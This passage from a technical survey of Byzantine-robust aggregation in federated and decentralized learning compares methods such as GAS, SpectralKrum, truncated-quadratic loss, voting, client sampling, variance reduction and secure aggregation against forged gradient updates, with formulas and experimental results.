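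GAS also improved the geometric median's results on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that is naturally heterogeneous because it is divided by writer. The geometric median alone stayed below 6% accuracy under all six attacks, and with GAS it reached between 69% and 86%. A rule can therefore estimate the mean too poorly for training and still help identify honest messages.

The number of groups is hard to choose because too many can reduce accuracy, even though the error bound implies that more are always better. Under the ALIE attack, accuracy with MultiKrum rose from 55.1% with 100 groups to 63.9% with 10,000, then fell to 57.7% when every coordinate formed its own group. With Bulyan, the best number was a million.

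GAS also needs an estimate of $f$. When ten of 50 workers used ALIE, accuracy with MultiKrum fell by 1.4 points if the server removed five workers and by 5.2 points if it removed 15. Keeping a few forged vectors does little harm under ALIE because they are close to the honest ones, but a single huge vector among the averaged messages would ruin the result.

### The best group and a cheap substitute

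GAS is one way to choose $n-f$ messages to average. Minimum diameter averaging and smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) instead compare every possible group of that size. SMEA picks the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Yi, You and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* that such rules have nearly optimal guarantees but require a lot of computation. With 17 workers and $f=4$ there are 2,380 groups to compare, and with 35 workers and $f=14$ there are about 2.3 billion.

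Yi and colleagues replace the search with the clustering problem of finding the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f$ nearest messages. This problem is also too hard to solve exactly for large $n$, so they consider only the $n$ messages as possible centres, choose the one with the smallest sum and return the average of its $n-f$ nearest messages. The sum for this centre is at most twice the smallest possible, and the procedure takes on the order of $dn^2$ operations, like NNM.

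The method is closely related to NNM. Each message's neighbourhood average is exactly its mixed vector under NNM. NNM passes all $n$ of these vectors to a robust aggregator, whereas the clustering rule returns the one whose neighbourhood is most compact. Its proved coefficient is

$$\kappa\le\frac{6f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

which equals the bound for the trimmed mean. With 17 workers, it is 0.43 for $f=1$ and 3.9 for $f=4$, compared with 3.7 and 23.8 for Krum with NNM.

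By this measure, the server needs neither the slow search nor a second aggregation step. However, the attack that sets the lower limit for NNM, with forged values just above −1, also works here when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. The most compact neighbourhood then contains the forged messages and leaves out the honest ones at 1. The coefficient is therefore at least $4f/(n-2f)$, or about 1.8 for 17 workers and $f=4$.

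### Structure in honest messages

Heterogeneous gradients can differ widely and still follow a pattern. Suppose that workers hold different proportions of the classes but that images of a given class are alike everywhere. This kind of heterogeneity is *label skew*. If worker $i$ has a share $p_{ic}$ of class $c$, and $g_c$ is the average gradient on that class, the worker's full gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)=\sum_c p_{ic}\,g_c .$$

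BOBA, which Wenxuan Bao, Jun Wu and Jingrui He presented in 2024, is a method for label skew. Under label skew with ten classes, all honest gradients lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, however many parameters the model has. A random forged vector would almost certainly lie outside that space.

This structure does not protect the server against the mimic attack, because copies of an honest gradient fit the pattern. It also fails to hold when the same class looks different across workers, for instance when two hospitals use different scanners. Mini-batch noise adds deviations even when the classes are alike.

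*SpectralKrum* relies on the looser assumption that honest updates stay close to a low-dimensional space the server can learn from earlier rounds. The server keeps the last 50 aggregates, removes those with extreme lengths and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the rest vary most. It projects the new messages onto these directions and selects $n-f-2$ messages by their Krum scores. Finally, it discards any selected message with too large a component outside the learned space and averages the others.

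The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$ with 100 workers, and the server samples ten of them per round. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over all rounds, and the attack columns have two Byzantine workers per round. The "min-max" attack shifts the honest mean while staying within the honest variation, and "adaptive steering" imitates the learned space.

| Aggregator | No attack | Label flipping | Min-max | Sign flipping | Adaptive steering |
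|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| MultiKrum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 39.6 |

*SpectralKrum* reports that its method has no consistent advantage under label-flipping and min-max attacks, because the forged updates stay inside the learned space. The paper describes the method as matching or exceeding MultiKrum under adaptive steering, but its measured average is slightly lower than MultiKrum's. The method was the slowest of the nine tested, taking about 1.3 seconds per round compared with 0.08 for the geometric median.

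Its poor result without attackers points to a problem with the assumption. The server learns the space, and the threshold for leaving it, from aggregates, which usually combine several workers' messages and vary less than any one of them. A worker may therefore exceed the threshold just because its data contain rare classes. The tests did not include bucketing or NNM, but MultiKrum, a much simpler calculation, did better in every column.

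### Changing the loss

RSA, which Liping Li and co-authors presented in 2019, lets each worker keep its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model. A penalty ties the copies to the server's model $\theta_0$. In the version with absolute values, the honest workers and the server together minimise

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\Big(\mathcal L_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\lVert\theta_i-\theta_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

The server's gradient depends only on whether each coordinate of $\theta_i$ is above or below that of $\theta_0$. A Byzantine worker can therefore contribute at most $\lambda$ in magnitude to each coordinate of the gradient, however extreme its message.

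The earlier example of 21 honest workers, eleven with +1 and ten with −1, shows how to choose $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the server's model settles at about 0.55. From $\lambda=1.05$ upwards, it settles at the honest mean of 0.05 because the penalty is strong enough to make all the copies agree. If a Byzantine worker joins and always pulls upwards, $\lambda=1.1$ gives 0.10, whereas the median would have returned 1.

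A suitable $\lambda$ must therefore be at least as large as the greatest honest deviation, but increasing it also strengthens the attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* points out that RSA's analysis also requires strongly convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

That paper changes the loss inside the aggregator instead. Its truncated-quadratic (TQ) rule looks for the point $v$ that minimises

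$$\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\min\big(\lVert x_i-v\rVert^2,\ \tau^2\big).$$

A message within a distance $\tau$ of $v$ counts as it would in an ordinary average. A message farther away adds a constant and has no pull at all, unlike under centred clipping. The server starts from a guess and repeatedly computes

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\lVert x_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

The theory prescribes the threshold

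$$\tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\Big(\lVert v-\bar x\rVert^2+\text{honest variance}\Big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest mean. In the first example, the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the forged one is −266. Starting from the true mean, $v=4$, the formula gives $\tau\approx7.1$. TQ keeps all four honest values, ignores the forged one and stays at 4. A step of centred clipping with the same radius moves to about 2.6.

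The server has to estimate the honest mean and variance. In each coordinate, it uses the median as the mean and the median distance from that median as the standard deviation, which gives 2 and 1 in the example. With a starting point of 2, the threshold is now only 2, so TQ discards the honest 10 along with −266 and returns 2, the same as the ordinary median. Robust estimates of spread ignore a minority of distant values, whether they come from attackers or from honest workers with rare data.

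With the ideal threshold, the paper proves the same coefficient for TQ and centred clipping,

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}},$$

which is 0.44 for 17 workers and $f=1$, and 6.2 for $f=4$. The bounds do not separate the two rules because a forged message just inside the threshold pulls as hard on TQ as a clipped one does on centred clipping.

The rules did differ in experiments with distant forged vectors. In the MNIST tests with 20 workers described earlier, TQ was more accurate than every other rule tested, with or without NNM or bucketing, for up to nine Byzantine workers. But these tests used only the strong version of inner-product manipulation.

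A broader comparison used six attacks but left out bucketing and NNM. With six Byzantine workers and 70% of the data split by label, TQ's lowest accuracy across the attacks was 92.1%, while every other rule fell to about 10% under at least one attack. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, four of them Byzantine, and 40% of the data split by label, TQ's lowest accuracy was 68.2% and the next best rule's was 53.3%. TQ also remained accurate when the server assumed the largest possible Byzantine minority, so it depends less on a good estimate of $f$.

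TQ lost its advantage when attackers stayed close to the honest messages. In that case, discarding distant messages removes honest ones and keeps the forged ones. With seven attackers among 20 workers on MNIST and half of the data split by label, TQ reached 91.5% under the ALIE attack, compared with 94.3% for the Huber rule, which the paper treats as equivalent to centred clipping.

### When the same messages have two explanations

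Yi and colleagues argue that no rule can beat plain averaging against every attack. In their example, four of 11 workers are Byzantine. In a *sneak attack*, the forged messages form a tight cluster inside the cloud of honest messages. In a *siege attack*, they surround it. The same 11 messages can fit either attack, but the honest mean lies on a different side of the plain average in each case, so any rule that improves on the average in one case does worse than the average in the other.

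TQ and the clustering rule resolve this ambiguity by assuming that distant messages are suspect. This works against a siege, but when the assumption is wrong, they remove honest workers with rare data and keep the attackers. ARC is more cautious because it shortens long messages instead of discarding them, and its extra guarantee depends on the starting model, which the server can choose.

Yi and colleagues instead have the server request more information from the workers. The server computes one candidate model from the most compact group of $n-f$ messages and another from the messages outside the most compact group of $f$. The workers evaluate both models on fresh data and vote for the one with the lower loss. With identically distributed data and 14 Byzantine workers out of 35, the two versions of this method had worst-case accuracies of 62% and 61% over six attacks. The best of six ordinary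 rules, all without bucketing or NNM, reached 20%.

Voting requires most honest workers to prefer the same model. With 14 Byzantine votes out of 35, at least 18 of the 21 honest workers must agree for the better model to win a majority. This is likely when all workers have similar data, but a worker that holds only sevens will vote for whichever model recognises sevens better. At $\alpha=0.1$ with seven Byzantine workers, voting still performed much better than the other rules under sign flipping. It performed only slightly better than plain averaging under ALIE, and plain averaging was best under inner-product manipulation.

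## Mixing under client sampling, local steps, variance reduction and no server

The guarantees for bucketing and NNM assume that every worker sends one gradient per round to a server that can read it. In federated learning with phones, the server instead contacts a small random sample of workers, and each takes several training steps before replying. Other systems have no server, or have one that must not see individual messages. These differences affect how many forged messages reach the mixing step, how far apart the honest messages are, and whether mixing is possible.

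### Sampling a few workers per round

If a tenth of all workers are Byzantine, a small sample will sometimes contain a much larger share. When the server samples one worker per round, training is safe for 500 rounds only if the server never draws a Byzantine worker. The probability of that is $0.9^{500}$, less than one in $10^{22}$.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a condition on the sample size. Suppose the server samples $\hat n$ of the $n$ workers and prepares its aggregator for $\hat f$ Byzantine messages, with $\hat f/\hat n$ between $f/n$ and one half. No sample in $T$ rounds contains more than $\hat f$ Byzantine workers, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if

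$$\hat n\ge\frac{\ln(T/\epsilon)}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\,f/n)},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The divergence $D$ grows as the tolerated share $a$ moves away from the true share $b$. A suitable $\hat f$ exists whenever

$$\hat n\ge\Big\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/\epsilon)}{D(1/2,\,f/n)}\Big\rceil+2.$$

With 150 workers, 15 of them Byzantine, 500 rounds and $\epsilon=1\%$, the logarithm is 12.2 and the divergence 0.51, so the server needs to sample 26 workers. Allouah and colleagues prepared for 11 Byzantine workers in their experiment with these numbers, although the inequality as printed requires 12. Both figures are conservative because the inequality uses an upper bound on the probability. Counting the possible samples directly gives the smaller values of $\hat f$ below, again for 500 rounds and 99% certainty. The other columns apply the earlier limits to the sampled group.

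| Workers sampled, of 150 | $\hat f$ needed | Least $\kappa$ for any rule | Proved $\kappa$, geometric median with NNM | Largest safe bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 7.0 | 1,800 | 1 |
| 26 | 9 | 1.1 | 81 | 1 |
| 40 | 11 | 0.61 | 35 | 1 |
| 60 | 13 | 0.38 | 19 | 2 |
| 150 (all) | 15 | 0.13 | 5.4 | 4 |

Fifteen sampled workers are thus enough for an honest majority in every round, but the aggregator must then tolerate almost half of its inputs being forged. Small samples affect bucketing the most. Buckets of four would be safe if all 150 workers took part, but even buckets of two are unsafe with a sample of 40. NNM still works with small samples, but its guarantee becomes too weak to be informative.

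In an experiment with NNM and the trimmed mean, where 30 of 150 workers were Byzantine, training on FEMNIST for 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers per round. This threshold agrees well with a direct calculation of the chance that Byzantine workers make up at least half of the sample in some round, which is 43% with 20 sampled workers and 1.3% with 30. The general formula would have required sampling 57 workers.

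With 1,000 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, a sample of about 190 brings $\hat f/\hat n$ down to the order of $f/n$. Beyond that, a larger sample can still improve the constant in the error that Byzantine workers cause, but not its order.

### Several local steps

In standard federated learning, a sampled worker starts from the server's model, takes $K$ gradient steps on its own data with a learning rate $\gamma_c$, and returns the total change. Dividing this change by $K\gamma_c$ gives, up to its sign, the average of the $K$ gradients. If $\gamma_c$ is at most of order $1/(LK)$, the proof by Allouah and colleagues bounds the expected variance of these averages among sampled honest workers by

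$$\frac{3\sigma^2}{K}+18\,G^2.$$

After many rounds, an error of order $\kappa(\sigma^2/K+G^2)$ remains. Taking more local steps $K$ therefore reduces the sampling noise term $\sigma^2/K$, much as a larger batch would, but doesn't reduce the heterogeneity term $G^2$. Worker momentum could remove the noise term, but it needs recent gradients from the same worker, and when the server samples 26 of 150 workers, each takes part only about every sixth round. It is an open question whether another method can remove the noise term in this setting.

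The limit on the learning rate matters because local steps pull each worker towards its own optimum. For example, if two workers with losses $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and $(\theta+1)^2/2$ both start at $\theta=0$ and use a learning rate of 0.1, their messages are 0.2 apart after one step and 1.3 apart after ten. The larger gap lets an attacker send a much more harmful message without standing out. With a learning rate of 0.01, the messages are only 0.19 apart after ten steps.

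Allouah and colleagues varied the number of local steps $K$ from 5 to 35 on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with a learning rate proportional to $1/K$. More local steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks, as expected from the bound.

### Variance reduction with resampling or bucketing

*Variance reduction* methods make sampling noise vanish as training proceeds. In SAGA, one such method, each worker stores the latest gradient it computed on each of its data points. When it draws a point, it computes the new gradient there, subtracts the stored one, adds the average of all its stored gradients and sends the result. The noise vanishes because new and stored gradients agree once the model settles.

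*Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) combines SAGA with the geometric median. In *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020), Peng, Wu and colleagues add resampling before the median. They compare the final errors of the four combinations for strongly convex losses. Without resampling, the error has a heterogeneity term of order $C^2G^2$, where $C=(2-2\delta)/(1-2\delta)$, and a similar noise term if workers send ordinary gradients. Resampling replaces $\delta$ with $s\delta$ in $C$ and multiplies the heterogeneity term by $(n-1)/(sn-1)$. The table shows the coefficients for 30 workers and $s=2$.

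| Method, with the geometric median | $f=3$: noise $\sigma^2$ | $f=3$: heterogeneity $G^2$ | $f=6$: noise $\sigma^2$ | $f=6$: heterogeneity $G^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 5.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Resampling | 3.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| SAGA | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| SAGA and resampling | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 17.7 |

SAGA removes the noise within each worker's data but does not address differences between workers. Resampling can reduce the effect of those differences but never eliminates it. With six Byzantine workers, resampling makes the bound worse, because up to 12 of the 30 averages may then contain a forged message.

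In the experiments, however, resampling helped at exactly this level. Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST with three workers per class. The six workers assigned to two of the classes were attackers that copied one honest worker instead, so no method could exceed about 80% accuracy. SAGA with resampling reached about 73%, while the geometric median deteriorated both with SAGA alone and with ordinary gradients. Resampling with $s=3$ or $s=4$ also worked, although six attackers exceed the theoretical limit of $n/(2s)$ in both cases. When only three of 30 workers attacked, a small neural network trained with SAGA did well even without resampling.

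SAGA needs a lot of memory. A worker with 2,000 images and a model of a million parameters would have to store two billion numbers. Its analysis also relies on unbiased gradient estimates, and robust aggregators are biased. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, avoid both difficulties with a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. In each round, one of two things happens:

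- With a small probability $p$, every honest worker sends its full gradient.
- Otherwise, each estimates on a mini-batch how much its gradient changed between the last two models, and the server adds this change to the previous aggregate.

In both cases the server applies a robust rule, such as a median after bucketing, to the $n$ resulting vectors. The noise in the estimated change shrinks as successive models move closer together.

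With an agnostic aggregator of constant $c$, the squared gradient falls to at most

$$\frac{24\,c\,\delta\,G^2}{p}.$$

The bound no longer contains the noise variance, but its heterogeneity term is now multiplied by $1/p$. To keep the average computation close to that of mini-batches, $p$ must be about the batch size divided by the number of data points per worker. With batches of 32 from 2,000 points, $1/p$ is about 60, and the bound exceeds the lower limit of order $\delta G^2$ by at least that factor. When workers share the same data, $G$ is zero, so this term is zero too. The main experiment tests that case, giving all five workers access to the whole dataset. Byz-VR-MARINA converged much faster than the alternatives, which confirms that it removes sampling noise but provides little evidence about how it handles heterogeneity.

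Gradient changes also help under client sampling, because smoothness limits how much an honest gradient can change between two models, and the server can clip any larger reported change. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) uses this clipping to limit the harm in rounds where Byzantine workers are a majority of the sample. Allouah and colleagues object that its analysis requires all workers to join occasional rounds, and that the final error is again of order $G^2/p$.

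### Neighbour averaging without a server

Without a server, each participant, or node, keeps its own copy of the model, trains it on its own data and combines it with the copies of others. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, combine the copies by a form of neighbour averaging. After a local step with momentum, each node

1. sends its model to all others and waits for $n-f-1$ replies, because faulty nodes may never answer;
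2. discards the $f$ received models farthest from its own;
3. averages the remaining ones with its own.

This resembles NNM with a single neighbourhood, built around a vector that the node knows to be honest. A server has no such vector, so NNM needs a robust aggregator as a second step, as Allouah and colleagues note in *Fixing by Mixing*.

The pivot lemma bounds the error from this second step. If all messages arrive, the squared error of the honest neighbourhoods is on average at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the honest variance. For 17 nodes, this factor is 0.5 with one Byzantine node and 2.5 with four. The corresponding bounds for a server that applies NNM and the geometric median are weaker, at 2.8 and 23.

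A trusted reference point also protects nodes with rare data. In the earlier example with honest messages of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a forged −3, a server with NNM returns 0.75, although the honest mean is 4. Without a server, three honest nodes also get 0.75, but the node at 10 keeps its correct average of 4. After the exchange, the honest nodes' models average 1.56, which is closer to the honest mean than the server's 0.75.

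But the honest nodes now hold different models, and a gradient computed at one model may be of little use at another. Averaging must therefore pull the models together faster than the local steps and the attackers drive them apart. In the analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, an exchange multiplies the variance of the honest models by at most $\alpha$ and moves their mean by a squared distance of at most $\lambda$ times the variance before the exchange. For $f\le n/11$, they prove that $\alpha\le0.988$ and that $\lambda$ is of order $f/n$. This guarantees only a 1.2% reduction in variance per exchange, but that is enough for the final error to be of order $(f/n)\,G^2$, as with a server. They extend the guarantee to Byzantine fractions below one fifth, but this requires about $f$ times as many gradient computations. Both limits are well below the one half that training with a server can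 tolerate. In experiments on two image datasets with a fifth of the nodes faulty, the method almost matched the accuracy of training without faults.

Exchanging models between all pairs of 1,000 nodes takes about a million messages. A fixed network with few connections needs fewer, but the effect of a forged update then depends on where it starts, according to *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026). With uniform mixing, the paper explains, the attackers' placement is irrelevant because a forged update that gets past the filter reaches every node in one round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) notes that existing methods for sparse networks need so many connections that removing any $2f-1$ nodes would not split the network.

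El Mrini and colleagues avoid fixed positions by having every node request models from $s$ randomly chosen peers in each round and combine them with its own model through a robust rule, such as NNM followed by a median. Because the honest nodes choose whom to ask, attackers cannot push their models onto everyone. The sampling problem from the beginning of this section is stricter here, since every honest node needs a good sample in every round. For 1,000 nodes, a tenth of them Byzantine, 500 rounds and 99% certainty, their formula gives $s=573$, which saves less than half of the messages. For a million nodes it gives only 780, because $s$ grows with the logarithm of $n$.

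These sizes keep the Byzantine share of each sample on the order of $f/n$. A direct count shows that, with 1,000 nodes, 30 peers would be enough if each sample only needed an honest majority, but accuracy would drop as it does with small samples at a server. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% Byzantine nodes, requesting models from random peers was nearly as accurate as exchanging models between all pairs.

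### Robustness without squares

The convergence results so far assume that the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. Even a loss as simple as $\theta^4$ violates this, because its curvature $12\theta^2$ is unbounded. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* lets the rate grow with the gradient, up to $L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i\rVert$. The server divides the aggregate by its length, so the learning rate alone sets the step size and steep regions don't cause overly large steps.

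With such steps, the guaranteed decrease in the loss depends on the length of the gradient minus twice the length of the aggregation error, and neither term has a square. The paper therefore restates robustness as

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert\le\kappa\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert.$$

After $T$ rounds, the smallest expected gradient length is at most $4\kappa G$ plus terms that shrink at the rate $T^{-1/4}$. The geometric median has $\kappa=2\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$, the square root of its earlier coefficient. The proved coefficient of the coordinate-wise median now contains a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

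The NNM result needs an additional assumption in this setting. A neighbourhood may leave out up to $f$ honest messages, and if these lie far away, they can account for most of the honest messages' total distance from the mean. The paper therefore assumes that no honest message lies farther from the mean than $C$ times the average honest distance, and proves

$$\kappa'=(8\kappa+4)\,\frac{f}{n-f}\,C.$$

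If $C$ is small, mixing still reduces the coefficient to order $f/n$, but rare data make $C$ large. In the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10, $C$ is 2. For the geometric median with 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, mixing improves this bound only if $C$ is below about 1.6. If $f$ honest workers share the same unusual data and the others agree, $C$ equals $(n-f)/(2f)$. The formula then gives $4\kappa+2$ for any number of workers, which is worse than the bound without mixing. The earlier proof with squares does not have this weakness.

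The experiments used NNM in every run, so they test the fixed step length, not the mixing. On MNIST split by class, with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, fixed-length steps reached 86% accuracy under bit flipping. Ordinary momentum reached 82% with a decreasing learning rate and 77–79% with a constant one. All three did about equally well under label flipping and an attack the paper calls "mimic". Unlike in the mimic attack described earlier, the attackers here behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean.

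### What the server has to see

A gradient can reveal information about a worker's data, even if the data never leave the worker. *Secure aggregation* addresses this with cryptography that lets the server compute the sum of many messages without seeing any of them. Most robust rules are incompatible with it because they compare individual messages.

Bucketing fits secure aggregation fairly well, because the server needs only the sum of each bucket. It can run secure aggregation within every bucket and apply the robust rule to the results. *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2022) describes a similar scheme, in which the server receives updates from groups of workers, resamples these group updates and computes their geometric median.

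This use of bucketing has three weaknesses:

- The groups must be small. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, a bucket can hold at most four messages. In a bucket of two, a Byzantine worker that colludes with the server can subtract its own message from the sum and reveal the other one.
- Workers usually have to know their group before they can encrypt a message for it. Attackers would then see the random order in advance, which raised the average squared error from 0.54 to 0.70 in the ten-worker example. Workers could prevent this by committing to their messages before the server draws the groups.
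- New groups in every round give the server new sums. If messages change slowly, as they do with strong momentum, a curious server could combine the sums from several rounds and solve for approximate individual messages.

Resampling is worse in the last respect because it produces $n$ overlapping sums of $n$ messages in a single round, which may be enough to solve for some or all of the messages.

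NNM requires the distance between every pair of messages. A cryptographic protocol could compute these distances without revealing the messages, but the server would still need the neighbourhood averages. If two neighbourhoods differ in one member, subtracting their sums reveals the exact difference between two workers' messages. A private version would therefore have to hide the distances, the neighbourhoods and the mixed vectors, and reveal only the final aggregate. That means running both NNM and the robust rule under encryption, with much more overhead than adding up messages.

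Workers can instead protect their data by adding random noise to each message, as in *differential privacy*. This noise affects aggregation like additional sampling noise. It raises the variance of the honest messages in proportion to the number of parameters, so forged messages can lie farther from the honest mean and still enter the neighbourhoods.

Removing the server does not solve the problem either. When all nodes exchange models, each model goes to $n-1$ other participants, some of them possibly Byzantine. Requesting models from random nodes reduces the number of recipients, but every recipient still sees a complete model. *Giskard*, whose random committees were mentioned earlier, is one of the methods that seek both privacy and robustness without a server.
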